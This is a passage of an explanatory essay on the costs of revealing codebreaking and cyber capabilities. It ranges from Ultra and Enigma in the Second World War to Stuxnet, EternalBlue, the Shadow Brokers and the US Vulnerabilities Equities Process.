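The dates do not fit that argument well. The Japanese navy had a prototype of the Red machine in 1928, and Japan used it at the London Naval Conference in 1930, a year before Yardley published. He therefore cannot have caused the programme, though he may have persuaded the Foreign Ministry to spend more on ciphers or to replace its older codes faster.

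The new machines did not end American access for long either. The US Army's codebreakers, led by Friedman, had taken over the Black Chamber's files and started again with a small staff. They broke Red in the mid-1930s and Purple in 1940. Red was fairly simple, and because Japan used the two machines side by side for a time, the codebreakers could use what they learned from Red against Purple. Yardley made the secret public, but it is unclear whether he did more than inconvenience his successors.

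### The *Chicago Tribune* and Midway, 1942

In the spring of 1942 the US Navy was reading parts of JN-25, the Japanese navy's main operational code. Like Naval Cipher No. 3, it combined a codebook with tables of digits to be added to the code numbers. The decrypts showed that Japan would attack Midway Island. In early June the Americans ambushed the Japanese fleet there and sank four aircraft carriers.

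On 7 June the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the US Navy had known of the Japanese plan in advance. The article did not mention codebreaking, but it listed Japanese ships by name, and the list closely followed a secret dispatch based on decrypts. The reporter, Stanley Johnston, had been aboard the carrier *Lexington* when it sank in May, and had seen the dispatch on the ship that brought the survivors home. He apparently did not realise what his article gave away. The Navy held the *Lexington*'s second-in-command, Morton Seligman, responsible for letting Johnston see the dispatch, which ended Seligman's chances of promotion.

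President Roosevelt's administration, which the *Tribune* bitterly opposed, sought indictments under the Espionage Act. To show a grand jury that the article had harmed the country, the Navy would have had to explain that it was reading Japanese messages. It refused, and in August the jurors declined to indict anyone. The proceedings remained sealed until 2016, but the case had already drawn attention to the article. A congressman, Elmer Holland, also complained in the House of Representatives that the paper had revealed the breaking of a Japanese code. This publicity gave Japan more chances to learn the secret.

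Whether anyone there learned it is still disputed. The Japanese navy replaced the JN-25 codebook in late May, before the article appeared, and again in mid-August. American naval officers blamed the second change on the *Tribune*. They had some reason to, because the book replaced in May had lasted about a year and a half and its successor lasted less than three months. But American marines had landed on Guadalcanal on 7 August, and the Japanese could have feared that the marines had captured codebooks there. The Japanese navy may also have attributed its defeat to spies, captured papers or the study of radio patterns, which can reveal a fleet's movements without anyone reading a message.

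The Japanese navy's later conduct is better evidence than the dates. It changed its codebook but kept the same kind of system, and the Americans learned to read it again. In April 1943 a decrypted message gave them the travel plans of Admiral Yamamoto, the commander of the Japanese fleet, and American fighters shot down his aircraft. The navy would hardly have sent his itinerary in this type of code if it had believed the Americans could solve it. If the article did lead to the change in August, it gave the codebreakers some months of extra work but did not expose their method.

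### Who gained and who paid

Baldwin's government got its breach with Moscow, Churchill his defence, Yardley his royalties and the *Tribune* its story. None of them had to make up for the lost intelligence. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, a minister who ignores the future value of an advantage will use it for any immediate gain. The ARCOS disclosure looks like such a decision, since ministers gave up a continuing source of Soviet secrets to win an argument about one raid. Hall had more to lose because he ran the organisation that would suffer if the Germans changed their codes, and he went to great trouble to find a version of the telegram that he could safely expose.

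The NSA's study of Room 40 concludes that disclosing decrypts is "immensely damaging" to future intelligence. 

Of these cases, only ARCOS clearly supports such a strong conclusion. An agency that depends on secrecy also has reason to blame publicity when a target improves its ciphers, but targets improve them for many other reasons.

Exposure did the least harm where the target could believe another explanation. German investigators preferred to suspect a traitor rather than a broken code, and Japanese officers apparently preferred almost any explanation to the idea that Americans could read JN-25. Even a target that understands what has happened must find a better cipher and use it properly. Japan's Red and Purple machines and Germany's Enigma were all improvements, but codebreakers defeated each of them within about ten years. Only the one-time pad defeated the codebreakers, and only where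 Soviet clerks had enough pages to use each one once.

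## How did the Allies act on Ultra without giving it away?

During the Second World War, the Allies protected their codebreakers' access to enemy messages by restricting who could read Ultra decrypts and how commanders could use them.

### From Bletchley Park to the commander

Bletchley Park at first attributed its army and air force decrypts to "Boniface", an imaginary British spy who ran agents throughout Germany. Readers who didn't know about the codebreaking would assume that someone had stolen a document. The codeword Ultra came into use in June 1941.

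MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, radioed summaries of the decrypts to special liaison units at the main army and air force headquarters. Each unit had its own radio and cipher staff, so ordinary signals clerks never handled the text. The liaison officer took a summary to an approved reader, stayed while he read it, then took it back and destroyed it. By the end of the war there were about 40 such units. The navy had a separate system because the Admiralty gave orders directly to ships. The Admiralty received full translations and used one-time pads for any Ultra it sent to sea.

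Few people read Ultra, but thousands helped produce it. According to History Today's *The Enigma of Ultra*, the staff at Bletchley Park grew from about 120 in 1939 to nearly 7,000 by early 1944. Meyer points out in *Der Fall WICHER*, a formerly secret NSA history of German suspicions about Enigma, that thousands of people knew the Allies were reading important German signals. Only a handful knew which ciphers the Allies were reading, how, and how quickly.

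German naval codebreakers similarly warned their readers to pass reports on only in urgent cases and in altered form. But according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, copies went to commanders in Norway, France and the Aegean and to missions in Romania and Italy, many of whom did not need them.

Under the most important British rule, a commander could act on Ultra only if a second source, such as a prisoner's interrogation or a radio bearing, could serve as a cover story (Ratcliff, *Delusions of Intelligence*). The rule increased what Axelrod and Iliev call stealth, but commanders sometimes had to wait for a cover story or give up the attack.

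### The supply convoys to North Africa

The German general Erwin Rommel depended on ships from Italy to supply his army in North Africa. At the end of June 1941 Bletchley Park broke an Italian machine cipher that carried messages about this shipping. Bletchley Park produced 600 decrypts from the cipher in July 1941 and 4,000 in July 1942, according to Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*. Harry Hinsley worked at Bletchley Park and later edited most of the official history of British intelligence in the war.

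When a decrypt revealed a convoy's location, the British sent an aircraft or submarine to "discover" it. They attacked only after making sure that the enemy had seen the searcher or heard its radio report. The convoy's crews could then truthfully report that a patrol had found them.

The British also had to deceive their own airmen, who might talk carelessly or be captured. If commanders sent only one flight and it always found a convoy, its crew would wonder why, so they sent two or three more to search empty sea. Axis officers concluded that the British had about 400 submarines in the Mediterranean and a large fleet of reconnaissance aircraft on Malta, when there were actually 25 submarines and at times only three aircraft.

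The attacks did great damage. Hinsley says that before and during the British offensive of November 1941, sinkings rose from 20 to 50 per cent of all ships that sailed. In October 1942, just before and during the battle of Alamein, the British sank 45 per cent of the cargo.

Once, five ships left Naples at a critical moment, and there was no time to send a patrol as cover. Churchill approved an attack anyway, and all five ships sank. To explain the attack, the British radioed congratulations to an imaginary spy in Naples. Some accounts add that the Germans deciphered the message and believed it, but there is less evidence for that than for the patrols.

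A cover story could hide the intelligence behind an attack, but Germany could still react to the losses. It misunderstood why its ships were being sunk, yet by the end of 1941 the sinkings had led it to strengthen its air force in the Mediterranean and send U-boats there. This neutralised Malta as a base, and the shipping decrypts lost their value for a time, although Bletchley Park could still read the signals.

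### Yamamoto and the refuelling points

Some targets were so hard to find by chance that any cover story was weak. A decrypt dated 14 April 1943 gave the details of Admiral Yamamoto's visit to Balalae, a small island near Bougainville. Four days later, American fighters flew more than 400 miles from Guadalcanal, met his aircraft on time and shot it down, killing him. The Americans spread a story that coastwatchers, Allied observers hiding on Japanese-held islands, had reported his departure.

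The case for the attack was that Japan had no other commander as able. But killing this one man risked the Americans' access to the Japanese fleet's messages. The gamble succeeded because the Japanese navy kept the same type of code, but the Americans could not count on Japanese officers being as unwilling to suspect their code as they had been after Midway.

Attacks on U-boat refuelling points carried a similar risk. U-boats met their supply vessels in remote parts of the ocean, at places arranged by radio. From June to August 1943 the Allies attacked these meetings as part of the offensive that, in Hinsley's judgement, finally crippled the U-boat command. The Germans noticed that Allied forces had turned up at every rendezvous between 3 and 11 August.

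In the same month German intelligence passed on a warning from an agent in the US Navy Department that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. Meyer says German intelligence considered this agent its best in Washington. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of Ratcliff's book, says little action followed. The German navy did order U-boats to change their Enigma settings using a codeword, which would shut out an enemy who had merely captured the printed settings, but it did not replace the machine.

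In March 1944 the Allies sank a U-boat and the tanker *Brake* at an Indian Ocean rendezvous without adequately disguising how they had found them. Some Allied officers feared that the attack had given the secret away. Meyer describes a "cipher crisis" on the German side, after which each U-boat received its own special settings. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats and by then the whole navy, accepted that radio direction-finding could explain the attack.

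The 1943 attacks are easier to defend than the one in 1944. In the summer of 1943 the Allies could cripple a force that had nearly cut Britain's supply line a few months earlier. By March 1944 they had largely won the Atlantic campaign, and they needed Ultra for the coming invasion of France. The British were generally stricter about cover than the Americans, and the two quarrelled over it.

### Did Churchill sacrifice Coventry?

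On the night of 14 November 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Coventry and killed more than 500 people. Historians and several wartime intelligence officers have rejected the still well-known story that Churchill had advance warning and deliberately let the raid happen to protect Ultra. F. W. Winterbotham, who had supervised the special liaison units, made this claim in *The Ultra Secret* (1974).

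The British learned from decrypts that the Germans were planning a large raid, but several targets remained possible, including London. They identified Coventry as the target only late on the afternoon of the raid, when they detected the radio beams that would guide the bombers. Churchill was on his way to a country house when he heard that London might be the target. He turned back and went up to the Air Ministry roof to watch for the bombers, which suggests that he did not know they were going to Coventry. The British also tried to counter the raid, but failed.

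Winterbotham wrote from memory, without access to the archives. *The German Enigma Cipher Machine* calls his book useful on how Ultra reached commanders in the field, but says it contains the errors natural in personal recollection. R. V. Jones, the scientist who led the British work on the beams, was among those who refuted the claim. Hinsley went further and found no substance in claims that Ultra was of any value during the Blitz. This probably understates its value, since decrypts had first helped Jones show that the beams existed.

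The supposed motive is also weak, because the beams were a source unrelated to Enigma and the British could have defended Coventry without exposing Ultra. The story probably survives because the rule about cover was real, and people can easily imagine a case in which following it would have meant losing a city.

### Why German inquiries kept clearing Enigma

The Germans had good evidence from the start of the war that Enigma was insecure. In 1939 they captured Polish documents containing decrypts of German messages. They interrogated captured Poles, but the Polish codebreaking bureau had kept its work so secret, even internally, that none of the prisoners could explain the method. In 1940 the German army tightened its procedures for telling the receiver how to set the machine and increased the number of plugboard cables, which swap pairs of letters, from six to ten. It then assumed that these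 changes had solved the problem.

The naval inquiry of October 1941 had the most lasting effect. The Naval Submarine League has published a digest of the historian Timothy Mulligan's study of it. In late September a British submarine had surprised two U-boats at a refuelling rendezvous in the Cape Verde Islands, and Dönitz told the naval staff that either the enemy had the ciphers or someone had committed treason.

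The investigators examined four incidents and found an innocent explanation for each. They thought a real trap would have involved more than one submarine, so the lone submarine must have been on reconnaissance. A British report of U-boats in the South Atlantic could have come from radio direction-finding and the recent sinking of a tanker. Sightings by ships and aircraft could explain British orders that routed merchant ships around the U-boats. The British had captured a submarine, U-570, but its crew had had time to destroy the most important cipher documents, and its cipher settings would expire at the end of October.

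Each explanation was plausible, but the investigators had to believe all four. If each had an even chance of being right, independently of the others, there was one chance in sixteen that all of them were. The investigators should therefore have been more suspicious after the fourth incident than after the first, though this did not prove that the British had broken the cipher, because the probability of that also depended on how likely it seemed beforehand.

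They also thought mainly about theft. They asked whether the enemy could have every document he needed, and concluded that if any one was missing, he would face a great deal of trial and error, which Bletchley Park had machines to do. Meyer describes similar reasoning in the German army, whose experts knew that an attack on Enigma would require a lot of punch-card equipment and doubted that anyone had built it. Nobody followed up when an Allied prisoner in North Africa told them that the British and Americans shared a large "park" of such equipment, probably a garbled reference to Bletchley Park.

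German secrecy made these mistakes worse. The navy apparently never heard about the Polish decrypts, and the armed forces high command never heard about the agent in Washington. Meyer blames a 1940 order from Hitler that restricted information to those who needed it.

The Germans also took false comfort from their own codebreaking. In 1970 Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the B-Dienst, still argued that Enigma had been safe, partly because the British messages his staff read would have shown signs of a break. But the Admiralty used one-time pads to encrypt the Ultra intelligence it sent to sea, so the B-Dienst could not read it.

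Ratcliff, in *Search for Security*, concludes that the naval investigators used flawed methods, ignored fairly obvious signs, and blamed Allied agents and, above all, radar. Meyer disagrees in part. Relying more on wartime documents than on post-war interrogations, he argues that from 1943 the Germans acted as if they knew the Allies were attacking Enigma on a large scale. They kept operational orders off the radio where they could, divided their traffic among more keys, and sent their most secret messages by a teleprinter cipher, which they considered completely safe but which the Allies were also reading.

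Meyer's evidence shows that German officials were concerned, but mostly about traitors and captured settings. They were slow to change the machine itself. A new rotor part that would have made Enigma much harder to break was ready for production in February 1943, but they put off a decision because they still thought Enigma was secure. The 12,000 parts they eventually ordered were nearly finished when the war ended. Meyer therefore rejects the doctrine that an enemy who learns of a codebreaking success will always end it. The Germans had learned something important in 1939, but not enough to know what to change.

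### The blackout of 1942

The October inquiry cleared the U-boat cipher, but it still hurt the Allies. The investigators thought the loss of U-570 made it more urgent to introduce Triton, a planned new set of keys. They also proposed that fewer offices receive U-boat messages. On 1 February 1942 the navy gave the Atlantic U-boats an Enigma with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley Park could no longer read their traffic.

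The Naval Submarine League's digest names Triton itself as the cause, but some U-boats were using Triton by October 1941, and according to Hinsley, the codebreakers were still reading naval Enigma with little delay until the end of January. The cause must therefore have been the fourth rotor. It had 26 positions, so the machines that tested possible settings had to do 26 times as much work.

The blackout lasted until December. Two months earlier, British sailors had recovered codebooks, including one for weather reports, from the sinking U-559. U-boats sent those reports with the fourth rotor in a neutral position, so codebreakers could find the other settings with their existing machines. To read the day's other messages, they then had only a few rotor positions left to test.

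Hinsley's figures for 1941 suggest how much the Allies lost. From March through June 1941, U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month. Bletchley Park then began to read the U-boats' orders with little delay, the Admiralty routed convoys around the U-boats, and the average fell to 120,000 tons for the rest of the year. One estimate, which allows for the growing number of U-boats, puts the saving at about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships.

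The blackout accounts for only some of the losses of 1942. For much of that year the U-boats were off the American coast, where many merchant ships sailed without escort. The blackout's effect is clearer from the autumn, when the U-boats returned to the convoy routes and losses there rose steeply. Sinkings fell after the Allies broke the U-boat cipher again in December, although more U-boats were at sea. They rose again in March 1943, when there were too many U-boats for convoys to avoid.

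The Allies could have done little to prevent the blackout. They had kept the secret, and their opponent introduced a better machine anyway.

### What concealment cost

Some of what the Allies gave up to protect Ultra is hard to count because it consists of attacks that never took place. When decrypts gave a U-boat's position in mid-Atlantic, the Allies usually waited to attack until they could arrange a cover story, such as a "lucky" sighting by an aircraft. Some U-boats must have escaped during the delay.

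The Allies also kept useful knowledge from people on their own side. Sir Arthur Harris, the head of British Bomber Command, was not allowed to read Ultra, though he received some of the information without its source. The historian Frederick Taylor argues that Harris resisted orders to bomb oil plants partly because he did not know that his superiors could read German reports of how badly such raids were hurting Germany. In August 1941, decrypts revealed massacres in the occupied Soviet Union, including massacres of Jews. The British government did not publish the details, for fear of exposing its source.

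The rules could also make it harder for the Allies to protect their own ciphers. German orders to U-boats showed that the B-Dienst was reading Naval Cipher No. 3. If the Admiralty replaced the cipher straight after such an order, the Germans might realize that the British had read it and suspect that Enigma was broken. The Allies therefore had a reason to tolerate the leak, even though the Germans were using it to sink their ships.

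There is little evidence that the Allies delayed replacing their compromised cipher to protect Ultra. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence* does not include protecting Ultra among its reasons for the delay in proving the leak before May 1943. The analysts had trouble reading the doubly enciphered German messages that contained the proof, and the Allied communications system was so complicated that nobody was sure which messages had gone out in which cipher. The history was secret, so its authors had no obvious reason to hide such a motive. However, they were explaining the delays of one American section and may not have known what the Admiralty was thinking. When the Allies did replace the cipher in June 1943, the Germans do not seem to have concluded that Enigma had been broken.

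### Secrecy until the 1970s

On 25 May 1945, shortly after Germany's surrender, Churchill asked the people who had received Ultra to stay silent. By Winterbotham's account, he said disclosure would damage future intelligence work and let the defeated countries blame Ultra for their defeat. The British also remembered what they had lost after Baldwin's speech in 1927.

The historian David Kahn suggested another reason in a 1974 newspaper review of *The Ultra Secret*. He wrote that poorer countries acquired surplus Enigmas and similar machines after the war and trusted them, and that Britain had helped make the machines available because their messages were easier to read than the buyers thought. This would have been an excellent reason for silence, but the claim rests mainly on Kahn's review, and published accounts do not support it with sales records or decrypts.

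There is better evidence that governments kept using machines of this type. Switzerland used its own version of Enigma into the late 1970s, and the NSA retired its last rotor machines in the 1980s. An account of how the Allies had defeated Enigma would have warned any government that relied on a similar machine. However, Meyer notes that West Germany's Foreign Office chose a much more secure machine after the war instead of going back to Enigma.

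The silence also made true reports easier to dismiss. In 1967 a Polish book revealed that Polish codebreakers had solved Enigma, but former German officers called the claim wishful thinking. Bonatz reasoned that the Allies would have boasted of such a triumph if it had happened. According to Ratcliff, the Germans changed their minds only in 1974, when Winterbotham published his book with official permission.

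By then computer-based ciphers were replacing rotor machines, so Britain had less to protect. Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer, had already described the early Polish and French work in a 1973 book. In *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*, Deutsch credits Bertrand's book and Winterbotham's with starting a flood of new information.

Until then, historians had described battles without knowing what some of the commanders had known. Günter Hessler, a former U-boat commander, wrote a history of the U-boat war for the Admiralty after 1947. He reported that the Germans had repeatedly investigated Enigma and judged it secure, and he concluded that Allied radar was the main cause of defeat. His explanation was believable because radar did matter a great deal, and the Admiralty could not correct him without revealing Ultra.

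## What happened when Stuxnet and the NSA's exploits escaped?

When an enemy learns that someone is reading his cipher, he replaces it and the codebreakers have to start again. If he gets hold of a software exploit, he can also copy and use it, and so can criminals outside the rivalry. This has happened to American tools at least twice. Stuxnet, a worm that copied itself from one computer to another, damaged an Iranian nuclear plant before it spread around the world. EternalBlue was an exploit that thieves took from the NSA and published.

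### The attack on Natanz

Iran enriches uranium at its Natanz plant in centrifuges, cylinders that spin very fast. Enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or, if enriched further, a bomb. In June 2012 the *New York Times* reported that a secret American and Israeli programme to sabotage the plant, called Olympic Games, had begun in 2006 and continued under President Obama. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015) reprints extracts from the article, which relied on unnamed participants. They said that the Americans had tested the worm on centrifuges that Libya gave up in 2003.

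The attackers worked hard to make the damage look accidental. The worm spent weeks inside the plant recording normal operations, then changed the centrifuges' speed in short bursts while the control room received signals that everything was normal. No two attacks were exactly alike, and the planners hoped the Iranians would blame bad parts or their own incompetence. Axelrod and Iliev add that the worm erased itself when it finished. A single large attack would have destroyed more machines but made the sabotage obvious, so the attackers gave up some damage to stay hidden, much as the Allies had with Ultra.

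How long Stuxnet stayed hidden depends on which version one counts. Axelrod and Iliev give 17 months. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis by the security company Symantec, dates the earliest sample to June 2009, a year before another security firm reported the worm on 17 June 2010. Symantec researchers later identified an older version. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, says someone had submitted it to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, more than two and a half years before the worm was first publicly reported. Outside experts could have examined that copy, but nobody recognised it as Stuxnet until well after the later versions had become known.

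The worm eventually used four zero-days. Axelrod and Iliev argue that this gave it low persistence, because Microsoft might have patched any of the flaws at any time, so the attackers had reason to hurry. Even if each flaw had a 90 per cent chance of lasting another year, independently of the others, all four would last in only 66 per cent of cases. But the risk of a patch cannot explain when the campaign began, because the 2007 version did not exploit any Microsoft flaw.

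Two of the four flaws were also less secret than the term zero-day suggests. Symantec found that another malicious program was using one of them by November 2008, and that a security magazine had published details of the other in April 2009. Microsoft did not patch them until August and September 2010, after researchers found them in Stuxnet.

### The escape

American officials blamed Stuxnet's escape on a programming error. According to D'Ascanio, the worm spread to an engineer's computer at Natanz and failed to detect that it had left the plant when he later connected the computer to the internet. One of Obama's briefers suspected that the Israelis had modified the code.

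Judging by the infection records, the worm may also have spread on its way to the plant. Each copy kept a list of the computers it had passed through, and Symantec used these lists to trace 12,000 infections to five organisations with a presence in Iran. The attackers had infected these organisations between June 2009 and May 2010, and the worm had then spread to other companies the organisations worked with. By late September 2010, about 100,000 computers were infected, some 60 per cent of them in Iran.

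Both explanations depend on the later versions copying themselves much more freely than the 2007 version, which McDonald and colleagues describe as less aggressive. This made the worm more likely to reach machines with no internet connection, but it also put the worm on thousands of computers whose owners might notice it. Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, suggests another motive in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017). He thinks the attackers realised in 2008 or 2009 that they were conducting the first field trial of a new kind of weapon, and relaxed their secrecy because the trial mattered more to them than delaying Iran.

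The attacks continued after Stuxnet became public in the summer of 2010. Obama heard that nobody knew how much the Iranians understood about the worm, and ordered the programme to continue. Within a week, according to the *New York Times*, a new version disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning.

Inspection records suggest that the loss happened earlier. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, concluded from International Atomic Energy Agency inspection reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, when it had up to 8,692 installed. That would be about one in nine of the installed machines, rather than one in five of those spinning. An Iranian official's statement in November 2010 that the virus had arrived "one year and several months ago" also fits the earlier date.

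The earlier date is probably right, since it rests on inspectors' counts rather than the memories of people who wanted the programme to look successful. If so, the attackers had gained most of what they wanted before they lost their secret. But Albright and colleagues could not prove that Stuxnet caused the loss of centrifuges. They found no confirmation that Natanz used the type of equipment the worm targeted, and up to ten per cent of these centrifuges could fail in a normal year.

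### How long did it delay Iran?

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program range from nothing to two years. David Sanger, who wrote the *New York Times* article, told an interviewer that the official internal estimate was 18 months to two years, but that some outside experts believed Iran had recovered fairly quickly (Michigan Public (2012)). An article published by Harvard's Belfer Center put the delay at "only a year or so". Axelrod and Iliev estimated six months, because the attack damaged only a fifth of the centrifuges and Iran seemed to have repaired them within two months. According to Iran Times, the Institute for Science and International Security later concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the enrichment plant's expansion in 2010 but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium.

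These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Iran's stock of uranium kept growing, so by that measure there was no delay. The official estimate is of the delay to Iran's ability to make a weapon, and it depends on how quickly Iran would have built more and better centrifuges without the attack. Nobody can check that, and the officials were judging their own programme. But the institute thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in all, which would make the loss of 1,000 more serious than the quick repairs suggest.

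Some of the delay came from the secrecy itself. Sanger said the Iranians dismissed staff and took centrifuges out of service while they tried to find out what was wrong. Once they knew about the worm, they could stop suspecting their own engineers, so exposure ended this source of delay even where the code still worked.

### What others learned from the code

By February 2011 Symantec had collected 3,280 samples of Stuxnet and published a long analysis of how it behaved. The worm attacked only a specific arrangement of industrial equipment, so a rival could not simply have turned the whole weapon on an American factory. It was easier to reuse the general lesson that a cyberattack could cause physical destruction, which any state could now see. Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, called Stuxnet the first major cyberattack to do so.

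According to Axelrod and Iliev, the attackers did not expect Stuxnet's code to escape, so they may not have properly weighed two consequences. Stuxnet broke a precedent against sabotaging industry by computer, which made it harder for the United States to object when others did the same. It also showed the people responsible for power, water and other essential systems, in America and elsewhere, that attacks on industrial controls were a real danger. This warning helped American defenders, but it presumably also made other foreign plants harder to attack.

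### The Shadow Brokers

The NSA lost EternalBlue to theft, and its own use of the exploit had apparently not given it away. The agency used it for more than five years, according to a *Washington Post* story reprinted as Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. Some officials discussed whether the flaw in Windows was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but they kept the exploit because it was so productive. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* quotes a former official who called the intelligence it brought in "unreal".

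In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers began to release tools from what security companies call the Equation Group, which is widely believed to be part of the NSA. They published samples and offered the rest to the highest bidder. After the NSA learned that the Shadow Brokers had EternalBlue, it privately warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in their largest collection, which held close to 300 megabytes of material according to a description quoted by Snopes (2017).

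Attackers used EternalBlue in the WannaCry worm, which began to spread on 12 May. WannaCry encrypted people's files, and the attackers demanded a ransom to restore them. It disrupted British hospitals and infected more than 300,000 computers worldwide, according to SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry*. In June another worm, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine and made computers unusable even if their owners paid. The US government later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

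Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya at billions of dollars each. The NSA's tools let both worms reach many computers quickly without anyone opening a file. The tools were not responsible for all of the damage, because the attackers wrote the destructive parts themselves and NotPetya also had other ways of spreading.

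Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accused governments of stockpiling software flaws that they could not keep secure, and compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military (Fortune (2017)). The comparison understates the problem in one respect, because anyone could copy EternalBlue without limit. But while nobody can remotely disable a stolen missile, Microsoft's patch could block the exploit on every computer whose owner installed it.

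The NSA made separate decisions about using the flaw, guarding it and disclosing it. An exploit that survives five years of use has high stealth, which in Axelrod and Iliev's model is a reason to use it often, as the agency did. The theft shows that the agency could not keep the exploit secure. It warned Microsoft only after the secret was lost, so it gave up little by doing so. The late warning still did a great deal of good, because without it the Shadow Brokers would probably have published a working attack on most versions of Windows before any patch existed.

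### Could the victims have patched?

Defenders of the NSA can fairly point out that most of WannaCry's victims could have protected themselves. Microsoft released its patch two months before WannaCry struck and more than three months before NotPetya. It had stopped supporting some old versions of Windows, and offered a free patch for those only once WannaCry was spreading, but most of the infected computers seem to have run Windows 7, which already had one.

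Many computers were still exposed, and The Conversation's *Should spies use secret software vulnerabilities?* argues that users would have had far more time to update if the NSA had told Microsoft five years earlier. Hospitals and factories often have to test a patch before they install it, and two months may be too short for that. Five years would have been enough for most of them, if only because they would have replaced many of the computers by then.

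Users also did not know how urgent this patch was. Goodin reports in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that the NSA officials who warned Microsoft failed to tell anyone else how serious the flaw was. A more prominent warning might have persuaded more people to patch, but attackers would also have learned which patch to study.

The study of slow patching that Axelrod and Iliev cite is little help in judging the victims. Its figures are for Microsoft, Apple and Linux, so they probably measure how quickly software makers produce fixes, not how quickly users install them. NotPetya is a harder case for the objection, because once inside a company's network it could use stolen passwords to reach computers that did have the patch, so a department that had patched its computers could be harmed because another had not.

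Earlier disclosure would also have had drawbacks. The NSA would have lost years of intelligence, whose value outsiders cannot judge, and skilled attackers could have worked out the flaw from the patch. But they would have had to build their own exploit, whereas the Shadow Brokers gave everyone a finished one. Slow patching was well known long before 2017, so an agency deciding whether to keep a flaw secret should expect many computers to be unprotected if the secret gets out, and should count that harm. Later in 2017, the White House published new rules for such decisions.

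### Buckeye and the captured tools

The Shadow Brokers were not the first outsiders to obtain NSA tools. In 2019 Symantec's *Buckeye* revealed that an espionage group had used a version of an NSA tool on 31 March 2016, more than four months before the first Shadow Brokers leak. Symantec calls the group Buckeye, and Axios and others link it to China. Its first known target with the tool was in Hong Kong, and an hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium.

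The tool, which was not EternalBlue, relied on two flaws, both zero-days at the time. Two exploits in the later leak relied on one of these flaws, which Microsoft patched in March 2017. The group seems to have discovered the other flaw itself. Lechtik and Grossman (2019) reached the same conclusion in *UPSynergy*, after examining the tool for the security company Check Point. Symantec reported this second flaw to Microsoft in September 2018, and Microsoft patched it the following March.

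Symantec could not establish how Buckeye obtained the NSA's part of the tool. The evidence best fits the theory that the group recorded an Equation Group attack as it crossed a network and built its own version from what it captured. Symantec thought it less likely that Buckeye got the tool from a poorly secured Equation Group server or an insider's leak. Either might have given the group a large collection, but it never used the program that the NSA's operators apparently used to manage their tools, which suggests that it had only a few pieces. *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, a press statement published by Scoop, went further than this evidence allows by presenting the affair as the first case Symantec had seen of a group recovering tools used against it and turning them on others.

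Ordinarily, a target that detects an attack can repair the flaw, and the attacker loses access. If Symantec's preferred explanation is right, the target instead captured the attack, which let it keep quiet and gain the same access to other people's computers. Codebreakers do not run this risk. When the Allies used Ultra to sink a U-boat, the Germans might have guessed that someone was reading Enigma, but the sinking did not give them Bletchley Park's methods. An exploit, however, has to reach the target's computer to work, so each use gives the target a chance to record it. Bao and colleagues had included this danger, which they called ricochet, in their model two years before Symantec published its evidence.

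Some people at the NSA had feared the same thing. The former official quoted by IBTimes UK warned that if a target discovered EternalBlue in use and turned it against the United States, the entire Defense Department would be vulnerable. Nothing so serious is known to have happened with Buckeye's tool. Symantec found it in use against targets in Hong Kong, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam, but lists none in the United States, although the group had mainly attacked American organisations before. Buckeye may have avoided American targets because the NSA was the one opponent likely to recognise the tool.

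For about a year before Microsoft's patch of March 2017, the foreign espionage group Buckeye could exploit a flaw that the NSA was apparently keeping secret for its own use. An earlier patch would have stopped Buckeye from using the flaw sooner, though not everywhere. Buckeye's tool remained in use until at least September 2018, a year and a half after Microsoft patched that flaw.

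## How does the US government decide whether to disclose a software flaw?

The rules that the White House published in November 2017 revised a seven-year-old procedure. American agencies had exploited software flaws since at least the 1990s, according to Healey's *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2016), and in the early 2000s the NSA developed an internal review that weighed the intelligence it would gain or lose by keeping a flaw secret. Agencies that defended American computers had no formal say, so in 2010 the government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to give them one. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a decision.

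The VEP was mostly not put into practice for its first three years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, recalls in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that only the NSA was reviewing flaws. It did so internally, and its decisions did not reach the National Security Council (NSC), where the White House coordinates the agencies.

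### Heartbleed

In April 2014 security researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in software that many websites used to encrypt their connections. An outsider could use it to read pieces of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years and had used it to gather intelligence.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, denied Bloomberg's report and said the agencies had learned of Heartbleed when the public did. To support the denial, it revealed that the VEP existed and said the process was "biased toward" disclosure. It did not mention that agencies had largely ignored the VEP until shortly before then. Bloomberg's report relied on unnamed sources, and for it to be true, the NSA would have had to find the flaw almost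 immediately after it entered the code in 2012.

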